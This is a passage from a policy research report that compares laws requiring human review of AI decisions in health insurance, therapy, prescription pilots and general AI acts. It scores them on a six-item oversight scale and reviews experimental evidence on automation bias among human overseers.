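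Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier House version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims, but the final text never mentions AI. It allows the director to consider AI advice but not to simply follow it, and the same limit applies to advice from a nurse or an outside contractor.

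Texas instead regulated the software. The Texas Legislature's final text bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly", but lets insurers use one for administrative support and fraud detection. An earlier draft also barred systems from suggesting, recommending or assisting in making a denial. Because legislators removed those words, an insurer can argue that software may recommend a denial as long as a person makes it. A patient could reply that a doctor who follows every recommendation lets the software make part of the decision.

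Maryland has the broadest ban on software making health care decisions. Under the codified text on CounselStack, a legal database, software "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services" for any reason, medical or not. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), as introduced, also required insurers to report whether they had used AI in adverse decisions, which suggests that its sponsors expected software to keep advising the people who decide.

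More states followed in 2026. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) adds Alabama. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) also lists Minnesota. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) applies to health insurers, many of which are exempt from the state's general law on automated decisions.

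| State | Who must decide or review a denial | Limit on software | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Physician or competent licensed professional decides | No denial, delay or modification on medical grounds | January 2025 |
| Maryland | Software may not replace the clinician's role | No denial, delay or modification | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | Physician or clinical peer decides | Not the sole basis | January 2026 |
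| Texas | Not specified in the new section | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Washington | Physician or licensed professional decides | Not the sole means | June 2026 |
| Iowa | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides | Initial review allowed; not the sole basis | July 2026 |
| Arizona | Medical director reviews each denial | None; director may not rely solely on any other source | July 2026 |
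| Minnesota | Human review | No denial solely by AI | August 2026 |
| Alabama | Not specified in the summaries | No decision solely by AI | October 2026 |
| Colorado | Clinician or other competent regulated professional reviews | No denial solely on AI output | January 2027 |
| Georgia | Qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | May not supersede the peer's judgment | January 2027 |
| Utah | Reviewer with independent medical judgment decides | Reviewer may not rely solely on any other source | January 2027 |

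Georgia's wording is unusual because it lets the AI system issue the denial after people complete their review. Washington's wording is close to California's and requires the reviewer to consider the same three things. Utah's wording repeats the key phrase of Arizona's act.

Two states have also restricted downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Indiana's rule has applied since July 2026. From January 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision, although software may still flag claims.

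These state laws do not cover traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. Since January 2026, a federal programme has used companies with AI tools to review some Medicare requests in six states, including Arizona, Texas and Washington.

### AI in therapy

Illinois's law on AI in therapy, HB 1806, took effect in August 2025. According to HMP Global, a healthcare events and education company, it bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or treating clients without a licensed professional. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

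The law requires prior approval for treatment plans, but therapists must conduct therapy conversations themselves and cannot let an AI lead them, even with approval.

Maine and Colorado adopted similar rules in 2026. According to Manatt Health, both let therapists use AI only for administrative or supplementary support and hold them responsible for its output. Vermont lets mental health professionals use AI tools if they review and approve the services. A Texas rule for behaviour analysts requires them to personally check all AI-assisted treatment material and record the check in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, analysts must also consider less intrusive options and write down their reasons.

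### New York's state agencies

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems in decisions about public benefits or people's rights and welfare unless the systems were under meaningful and continuing human review. Reviewers had to be trained, understand the system's limits and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. The act was broader than the insurance laws, but it did not clearly require a person to decide each case, because an agency could have met the standard by supervising a system as it ran.

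Legislators amended the act in early 2025, shifting it towards a public inventory of state AI systems and disclosure of automated hiring tools. The December 2024 wording is therefore poor evidence of what agencies must do now, and a coder should grade only the amended text.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily exempt a company from certain rules so it can test an AI service. In January 2026 it made such an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term with three phases of review. Doctronic must report monthly how often doctors agreed with the system. The state can end the agreement at any time, and patients keep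 their right to sue.

In the first phase, a doctor reviews each request before the pharmacy receives the prescription. Drug Topics (2026) reports that this phase covers the first 250 requests, but Hooper, Lundy & Bookman reports 250 for each drug class, which would take far longer to complete.

Two later pilots reduce the checks in similar steps. In March 2026, Utah's AI office approved Legion Health's system for renewing psychiatric medication. In October, the state let Nolla Health's AI write new prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

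| Pilot | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews afterwards | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health, new prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Legion's doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 cases (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). The system must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

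After a pilot's first stage, a wrong prescription can reach the patient before a doctor sees it, and in the sampling stage a doctor might never see it.

Doctronic's early results suggest the first stage is necessary. Over five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, doctors would disagree with about 22 of every 250 recommended renewals. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so the 91% figure is only a rough guide. A disagreement also doesn't mean the renewal would have harmed anyone.

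The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the concern about the pilot's first phase but not the later ones. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected that such pilots make human review episodic instead of continuous.

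Utah's two policies are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes refusing care from granting it. From January 2027, a person must use independent judgment before an insurer refuses care, whereas the pilots give patients a drug they have asked for. But renewing a prescription can also cause harm, for example if the system misses a side effect the patient has developed.

### Why strict duties pass in these fields

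States already license doctors and therapists and reserve certain work for them, so California's legislators only had to clarify that an existing rule about clinicians also applied to software. They could not have done this for hiring or lending, because recruiters and loan officers generally need no comparable licence to turn someone down. The added burden was also modest. Insurers' associations said that they did not use these tools in isolation and that health professionals already monitored them, according to *SB 1120* (2024), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

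Those associations objected mainly to a draft clause that would have required the reviewer to work in the same specialty as the patient's doctor or a similar one. The enacted law requires the reviewer to be competent in the clinical issues but not to work in a matching specialty.

Doctors also had an organisation in each state, and they had a reason to support these laws because they spend much of their time arguing with insurers. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120. In *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), the Arizona Medical Association says it introduced that state's bill. Maryland's medical society testified for HB 820. In Nebraska, even an insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield, worked with the medical and hospital associations on the law.

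Medical associations do not support every oversight law. The year after SB 1120 passed, the California Medical Association led a health care coalition that defeated AB 1018, a much broader bill on automated decisions. AB 1018 could have applied to doctors and hospitals that use AI, whereas SB 1120 applied to insurers.

Harm is also easier to see in insurance than in hiring. Patients know when they are refused treatment, and their doctors can explain why the refusal was wrong, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her. When California debated SB 1120, a class action had already accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitation for sick patients. Public anger at insurers grew after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, according to the Mountain View Voice. That anger may have helped the bills of 2025, but it came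 too late to influence California's law, which the governor had signed in September.

These explanations fit the laws that passed, but they don't predict which bills will pass. Every state has doctors and patients who dislike denials, yet legislators introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in 2026 and enacted only a handful. Party control seems to matter less. According to NationofChange's *States introduce AI bills affecting health care* (2025), Randi Seigel, a partner at Manatt, told Axios that Republican and Democratic states were copying each other's provisions. The Texas Senate passed its bill 30 to 0.

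### Can a clinician sign without reading?

If an insurer's software proposes 300 denials a day and one medical director has eight hours to review them, she has 96 seconds for each (the figures are invented). None of the insurance laws described here sets a minimum time per file, so their wording does not make this workload unlawful in itself.

California requires the clinician to review and consider three kinds of information, and Arizona requires independent judgment on each denial. A medical director who reads only the software's summary before signing a denial breaks both rules. In states that merely forbid decisions made solely by AI, the insurer can more easily argue that the director's signature is enough.

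Proof is the greater difficulty because these statutes, unlike Colorado's general rules, contain no presumption that the software influenced the decision. An inspector could compare the number of denials with the hours worked, but would first have to ask the insurer for both figures. The Texas rule for behaviour analysts makes proof easier because it requires a record of each check.

Nebraska reduces the motive for careless denials. Insurers' reviewers may not earn more by issuing more denials. The patient's doctor can ask to discuss a refusal with the responsible clinician within three business days, which may discourage reviewers from denying requests without reading the file. If the insurer misses its deadline for a decision, the treatment counts as authorised, so the insurer cannot gain by leaving requests unread.

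### Evidence for the six items

| Item | California, SB 1120 | Arizona, HB 2175 | Texas, SB 815 | Illinois, HB 1806 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding; some public plans need federal approval | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Scope | Medical-necessity decisions by health insurers | Same, denials only | Denials in health insurance | Therapy and psychotherapy |
| Timing | Clinician decides before a denial takes effect | Review before denial | Software may not make the denial | Approval before use of an AI-drafted plan |
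| Power | Makes the decision | Independent judgment on each denial | Not specified in the new section | Approves or rejects the plan; conducts the therapy |
| Capability | Licence and competence in the clinical issues | Medical director | Not specified in the new section | Professional licence |
| Enforcement | Penalty per failure, amount not in the act; wilful breach by a health plan is a crime | No penalty in the act itself | Audits at any time; no penalty in the new section | Up to $10,000 per violation |

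The entries for Arizona and Texas may understate the duties because both acts add short sections to longer insurance codes, which contain general penalties. The Texas code also has separate rules on who may review care. Utah's pilots have no column because they relax existing rules for individual companies rather than impose a duty on a whole sector.

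## How do the laws score on one scale?

The EU AI Act's duties on providers and deployers score 17 out of 18 for their text, the highest of the ten legal texts graded below. Their applied score on 6 December 2026 was 0 because they had not started to apply. The strictest duty that applied on that date was California's rule that only a clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, which scored 13.

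### Text scores

Each duty gets 0 to 3 points per item. A dagger marks a score on which two careful coders could differ.

| Duty | Force | Scope | Timing | Power | Capability | Enforcement | Text score | Human-involvement threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 3† | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **17** | Yes |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act and decree | 3† | 3 | 2† | 1† | 1 | 1 | **11** | Yes |
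| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | No |
| China: generative AI measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | No |
| China: data-protection law, Article 24 | 3† | 3 | 1 | 0† | 0 | 3 | **10** | Yes |
| Brazil: Senate text (bill) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2† | 2† | 3 | **14** | Yes |
| Colorado 2024: appeal | 2 | 2† | 1 | 1† | 0 | 2 | **8** | No |
| Colorado 2026: human review | 2 | 2† | 1 | 2 | 3† | 2 | **12** | Yes |
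| California: ADMT opt-out or appeal | 2 | 2 | 1† | 2 | 2† | 2 | **11** | Yes |
| California: health insurance, SB 1120 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2† | 2† | **13** | No |

The EU row combines the provider's and deployer's duties by taking the higher score on each item, because both duties concern the same overseer. Alone, the provider's duty would score 14 because it does not require anyone to be competent, and the deployer's would score 15 because it gives the overseer "authority" without listing any powers. Brazil's row shows the score for the supervision duty in Article 8. The bill's separate right to human review does not score higher on any item.

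Article 24 is the strongest of China's general rules. The ban on automatically generated prescriptions would get 11 points even if it got none for enforcement, but it covers only online medicine.

Japan's Act and China's generative AI measures contain no oversight duty, so there is nothing to grade. A coder who did find a duty would change the score by much more than a point. For example, a coder who read the Chinese article on complaints as requiring a person to handle them would give the measures a score of about 6.

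Japan's voluntary business guidelines would score 8, the same as Colorado's 2024 clause, because they cover every sector and advise companies to monitor AI and keep it under human control. But Colorado's clause would have been legally binding, and the guidelines are not. This difference is a good reason to treat obligation as a necessary condition, as Bélanger and Fontaine-Skronski do, and the table includes only binding texts and one bill. South Korea's row leaves out the ministry's notice and guidelines, which would add two points for power and two for capability if they were binding, raising the country's score from 11 to 15.

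Six rows have a human-involvement threshold, but these thresholds can work very differently. Careful human review can take a Korean lender's credit-scoring system out of the high-impact class, while an EU lender's system stays high-risk even with that review. Brazil's threshold applies mainly to student selection.

### Scores that coders could dispute

The EU gets 3 for force because Article 14 opens with an unqualified requirement for effective oversight. A coder who thinks "as appropriate and proportionate" limits the whole duty would give it 2. South Korea also gets 3. Its operators may rely on equivalent measures under other laws, but those measures are presumably still oversight. A coder who thinks this lets operators avoid oversight would give it 2. China's Article 24 would drop to 2 if a bank could respond to an objection by closing the application instead of having an officer decide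 it.

Both Colorado acts score 2 on scope because they bind deployers "doing business" in the state, which clearly covers companies. A coder who thinks a state agency also does business would give them 3.

South Korea's 3 for scope is more secure than critics of the law might expect, because the item counts areas of use and kinds of organisation, not the number of systems a law covers. *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) reports that when the government announced its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry feared for its competitiveness. One of the main complaints was that the definition of the systems covered was too narrow. If it is, the duty could apply to few products even though it formally covers ten areas.

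South Korea's timing score depends partly on translation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes Article 34 as requiring a mechanism for "human intervention and supervision", which fits supervision during operation and justifies a 2. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) uses "human management and supervision", and Shin & Kim uses "human supervision and oversight". Neither wording makes clear whether anyone has to act while the system is running, so a cautious coder would score it lower. California's ADMT rules get a 1 because a business can choose to offer only an appeal, but a coder who gives weight to the opt-out, which people use before the decision, would score them higher.

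**Power.** South Korea gets 1 because a supervisor must at least be able to look at what the system does. It would get 2 if supervision includes intervening. China's Article 24 gets 0 because it doesn't mention a reviewer, but it would get at least 1 if an officer has to decide after the applicant objects. Brazil gets 2, or 3 if "intervene" includes switching the system off. Colorado's 2024 act gets 1 because it provided for an appeal with human review but gave the reviewer no express powers, although one could argue that an appeal is meaningless unless it can change the result.

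**Capability.** Brazil's supervisors must be able to understand and interpret the system, which amounts to competence, but a coder looking for a training requirement would take a point off. Colorado's 2026 act gets 3 because it requires training, authority and access to information. It would get 2 if "support" also had to include protection from pressure by managers, which is in the draft rules but not the act. California's ADMT rules get 2 for requiring that the reviewer understand the output and have authority to overturn it, though a coder who considers that enough support would give them 3. SB 1120 would also get 3 if the clinician's licence guarantees her independence from the insurer.

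SB 1120 allows a penalty for each failure but does not name an amount, so a strict coder might score its enforcement 1 instead of 2.

The EU clearly earns its 3 for enforcement, although the list of finable breaches in Article 99 does not mention Article 14. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the list includes the provider's obligations under Article 16, one of which is to meet the human oversight requirement. The EU's 2026 amendments also let the AI Office impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on firms it supervises, for instance when they defy an order to correct a breach. These payments do not raise the EU's score because 3 is the maximum.

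### Applied scores on four dates

A dash means that the text did not exist yet or was no longer law.

| Duty | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 6 Dec 2026 | 31 Dec 2027, as scheduled | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | Enacted; duties postponed |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | Applies; fines suspended |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | In force; no oversight duty |
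| China: generative AI measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | In force; no oversight duty |
| China: Article 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Applies |
| Brazil: Senate text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bill; not enacted |
| Colorado 2024 | 0 | 0 | – | – | Repealed before it applied |
| Colorado 2026 | – | – | 0 | 12 | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California: ADMT | – | 0 | 0 | 11 | Adopted; duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
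| California: SB 1120 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | Applies |

Three of the four laws with the highest text scores had an applied score of 0 on 6 December 2026. The reasons differ, and each calls for a different response from companies. Colorado's duty was less than four weeks away, so an employer there needed a trained reviewer almost immediately. A supplier of hiring software in the EU had another year, and a company in Brazil had no date to plan for.

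Without the Digital Omnibus, the EU's applied score would have been 17 on 6 December 2026. The score for the end of 2027 is 17, but older systems are exempt, so it will cover mainly stand-alone systems that reach the market from 2 December 2027. There will be very few of these by the end of that month.

South Korea scores 10 because its fines are suspended, but a coder who counts the ministry's corrective orders would leave the score at 11. The scores for the end of 2027 are based on the assumptions that South Korea's grace period has ended by then and that no court suspends Colorado's new act.

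People in the EU had a right to a human decision even when the AI Act scored zero, because Article 22 of the GDPR applied on all four dates. Article 22 would score at least as high as China's Article 24 on every item, so a rejected loan applicant in Paris was no worse protected than one in Shanghai. The EU row scores only the AI Act, so comparing it with China's second row compares an AI law with a data-protection law.

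If legislators keep to the timetable, the applied scores at the end of 2027 will match the text scores for every duty in force. Brazil's text, which scores 14, will be the only high-scoring one not yet in force.

### Does the order depend on the method?

The next table shows the results of other calculation methods. It omits the two texts without an oversight duty. The last column gives the lowest and highest totals possible when any combination of the disputed scores moves one point towards the rival reading.

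| Duty | Text score | Scope doubled | Enforcement doubled | Geometric mean | Lowest item | Range with disputed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | 17 | 20 | 20 | 2.80 | 2 | 16–17 |
| Brazil: Senate text | 14 | 17 | 17 | 2.29 | 2 | 13–15 |
| California: SB 1120 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 2.04 | 1 | 12–14 |
| Colorado 2026 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 1.91 | 1 | 11–13 |
| South Korea | 11 | 14 | 12 | 1.62 | 1 | 9–12 |
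| California: ADMT | 11 | 13 | 13 | 1.78 | 1 | 11–13 |
| China: Article 24 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 9–11 |
| Colorado 2024 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8–10 |

The EU ranks first under every scoring method except the lowest-item method, which ties it with Brazil. In the table, the EU scores at least as high on all six items as every other duty except SB 1120, so no set of positive weights could put any of those duties ahead of it. SB 1120 scores higher only on timing, because it requires prior approval while the AI Act requires only supervision. Timing would have to count more than five times as much as each other item to outweigh the EU's lead on scope, power, capability and enforcement. A patients' group might defend that weight for decisions about urgent treatment, but it would be hard to justify on a scale that also covers hiring and credit.

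Brazil stays second under both changes of weight and under the geometric mean. It could lose that place if disputed scores are read differently, because SB 1120 could reach 14 while Brazil fell to 13. Even on the least favourable readings, Brazil stays ahead of South Korea, China's Article 24 and Colorado's 2024 clause. These comparisons are all based on the wording of Brazil's bill, so a vote in the Chamber could overturn them.

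Rankings in the middle of the table change much more with the weighting. California's SB 1120 scores one point higher than Colorado's 2026 act, but they tie if scope counts twice, because SB 1120 covers only health insurance. South Korea's position changes most. Doubling scope puts it level with SB 1120 and Colorado's act at 14, while doubling enforcement drops it below China's Article 24, which carries turnover-based fines. South Korea and California's ADMT rules tie at 11 when all criteria count equally, and each leads under one of the two alternative weightings, so there is no good reason to call either stricter.

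The geometric mean gives both China's Article 24 and Colorado's 2024 clause a score of 0 because neither requires a competent reviewer. The plain sum is more sensible here, though it gives a generous score to a provision that may not guarantee that a person will make a new decision.

Colorado's 2026 clause scores higher than the state's 2024 clause under every method. It scores the same on four items and higher on power and capability. But the scores cover only the two review clauses, not the other duties the legislature dropped, so the higher score does not mean Colorado's law as a whole became stricter.

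The eight duties form 28 pairs, and 14 of these keep the same order no matter how the disputed scores change. In seven of the 14, the EU ranks above another duty. Brazil stays ahead of three duties, SB 1120 stays ahead of China's Article 24 and Colorado's 2024 clause, and the newer Colorado and California rules both stay ahead of the 2024 clause. Most of the other gaps are only one or two points, which is too small to rank one law above another when a single person coded the scores.

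### Why published rankings look different

No published ranking rates human oversight duties separately, so these scores can't be checked against one. Several rankings put the same jurisdictions in a very different order, mostly because they measure something else.

*AI legislation*, by the technology website Comparitech, is the closest in design to the six-item scale. It scores 178 countries out of 14. Denmark, France and Greece got 13, the other EU countries 12, South Korea 10 and the United States 4. The EU again scores higher than South Korea, but by less. Most EU countries have 86% of the available points and South Korea has 71%, compared with 94% and 61% on the six-item scale.

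Much of the difference comes from yes-or-no scoring. Comparitech gives one point for any fine, so South Korea's maximum of 30 million won earns as much as the EU's 3% of turnover, even though Comparitech calls the Korean fines "fairly paltry". It also gives South Korea points for protecting workers and preventing bias because the Act aims to protect human rights and dignity. Such an aim would earn nothing on the six-item scale. Comparitech's results also need some caution because it reports that no country has addressed the environmental impact of AI, yet awards the EU a point for doing so.

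Japan shows the sharpest contrast. The 2026 index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation in Washington, sorts 90 countries into five tiers. It puts Japan in the top tier, above France and Germany, and China in the fourth. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) lists the index's twelve metrics. Seven measure whether a country has endorsed or implemented international texts such as the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. None measures whether a person must oversee an AI system, so Japan can score very well without requiring any company to employ a reviewer.

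Rotenberg, who directs CAIDP, also lists "human oversight" among the key provisions of Japan's new law, but the translated Act has no such provision. Such a provision would not explain Japan's place anyway, because CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) named Japan among the leaders in April 2025, before the Act existed. That edition also put South Korea in the leading group, so the two countries were close on democratic values even though they are 11 points apart on oversight.

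The United States' position depends on whether state law counts. Comparitech excludes it, which leaves out almost every American duty described so far. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state legislation may have kept the country in the middle of a prominent annual index of democratic AI policy. The six-item scale has no US total because an average of SB 1120 and Colorado's act would not describe the law in any state.

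An index from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University almost reverses the order, with the United States first and China second. The centre's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) praises China for balanced growth, sharing the benefits of AI and managing risks. A country could improve on balanced growth and benefit-sharing without giving any loan applicants access to an officer.

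China's generative AI measures score zero, yet Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) names China, among 14 jurisdictions, as the most extensive example of binding AI duties created through amendments or secondary legislation. Both results can be right, because China's duties mostly concern content, security and labelling. Cullen International's top group, four jurisdictions with comprehensive legislation, includes proposals as well as adopted laws. Grouping them together is reasonable for mapping regulatory approaches, but it would hide the difference between Brazil's text score of 14 and its applied score of 0.

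Classifying laws without rechecking their status can mislead even more. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) sorts the rules of five "early movers" by features such as coverage and enforcement. It covers the EU's AI Act, a US executive order, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, China's generative AI measures and Brazil's bill. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the paper appeared, and Canada's proposal died the same year. By December 2026, only the EU and Chinese texts were in force.

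## Does a stricter text lead to more effective oversight?

A stricter text does not by itself lead to more effective oversight. Experiments have compared overseers, screens and AI systems, not laws, so they cannot show directly that a stricter law prevents more bad decisions. They can test the assumption behind the laws that a person who is free to reject a system's output will do so when it is wrong. People often fail to reject wrong outputs, even when they are experts and have been trained.

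### Professionals who oversaw a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI with people who hire and lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

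The researchers then trained models to predict that performance. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use either attribute.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked alone, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's grades. All were paid according to how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

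The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. They had favoured women when working alone. That preference disappeared when they used a fair model, and they favoured men when they used a generic one. The fair models did not remove the bias based on nationality.

These overseers often overrode the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Its discrimination still affected their choices, so counting overrides would have made the oversight look more effective than it was.

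Only a few euros were at stake, and unlike an overseer under the EU's AI Act, participants could not switch the model off or report it. But follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that real workplaces add other problems. Participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

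People in an American experiment followed the AI's recommendations much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes per vacancy. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so following the AI rarely meant passing over someone clearly better. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

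### How experts respond to wrong advice

Researchers can test oversight more cleanly in medicine because they know the right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

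| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists would count as competent under the laws compared here, and all were free to reject the suggestion. But an error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the system was simulated, so the figures are a poor guide to how often doctors make mistakes in a clinic.

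Other estimates are lower or count something different. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure made the bias more severe but not measurably more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on Article 14 of the AI Act, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That figure is a share of errors, not a measure of how often the bias occurred, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 7%.

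A recommendation can also change how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw no recommendation kept a cautious threshold, while those who saw one became more willing to say yes. Experts were better than novices at telling good cases from bad, but their threshold shifted too. An employer who checked only overall accuracy could miss this shift.

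Small amounts of extra effort can also make oversight less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A bank that makes its officers justify each override in writing, but not each approval, likewise makes overriding the AI take more effort than approving its output.

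### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against relying on these mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and sorted them by strictness. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven, the strictest, require "meaningful" human input.

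Green argues that moving up this scale does not help much. An agency can escape the first kind of rule by adding a token reviewer. Discretion lets officials make things worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and detained them. Meaningful input usually means that reviewers can override the system, understand it and consider other information. But people tend to override at the wrong times, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. Automation bias also persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

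He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do. It can be harder to judge whether a prediction is right than to make one.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Lower-ranking staff took the blame for a tool that the leadership had chosen. Green would instead make an agency justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before using it.

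The evidence is strongest against rules that require a person to review a system's recommendations case by case. Green defines oversight this way, which leaves out much of what Article 14 of the AI Act covers. For example, a credit officer can notice that refusals in one postcode have doubled without predicting any single applicant's outcome better than the model does. None of the experiments above tests this kind of oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls "systemic" and treats as a separate layer from real-time correction.

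How well his second criticism applies depends on what else a law requires. In the EU, human oversight deals with the risks that remain after a provider meets its other duties on testing, data and accuracy, so the provider cannot use oversight to excuse a model that fails those duties. The criticism applies more to Colorado, because its 2026 act dropped the duty to assess a system's impact but kept the right to human review.

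### Do training, time and feedback help?

One reply to Green is that the experiments tested unprepared people in bad conditions. According to Gaube and colleagues, good conditions would include knowledge and motivation, a system that shows its uncertainty, clear responsibilities, and enough time. They warn that poor design gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. That is plausible, but some of these conditions are much better supported than others.

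Training has a weak record so far. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the faulty advice from lowering the doctors' scores.

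Short interventions do a little better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants did a simulated diagnosis task with a biased assistant. Telling people that the assistant was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also reduced the bias that people picked up from the assistant. But in the third experiment, people who used the assistant with a warning still made more errors than people who had no assistant. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes rose by 13% when people took a test of unconscious associations before screening.

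The evidence is strongest for feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines 74 studies that together had shown that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies gave any participants the correct answer after each case.

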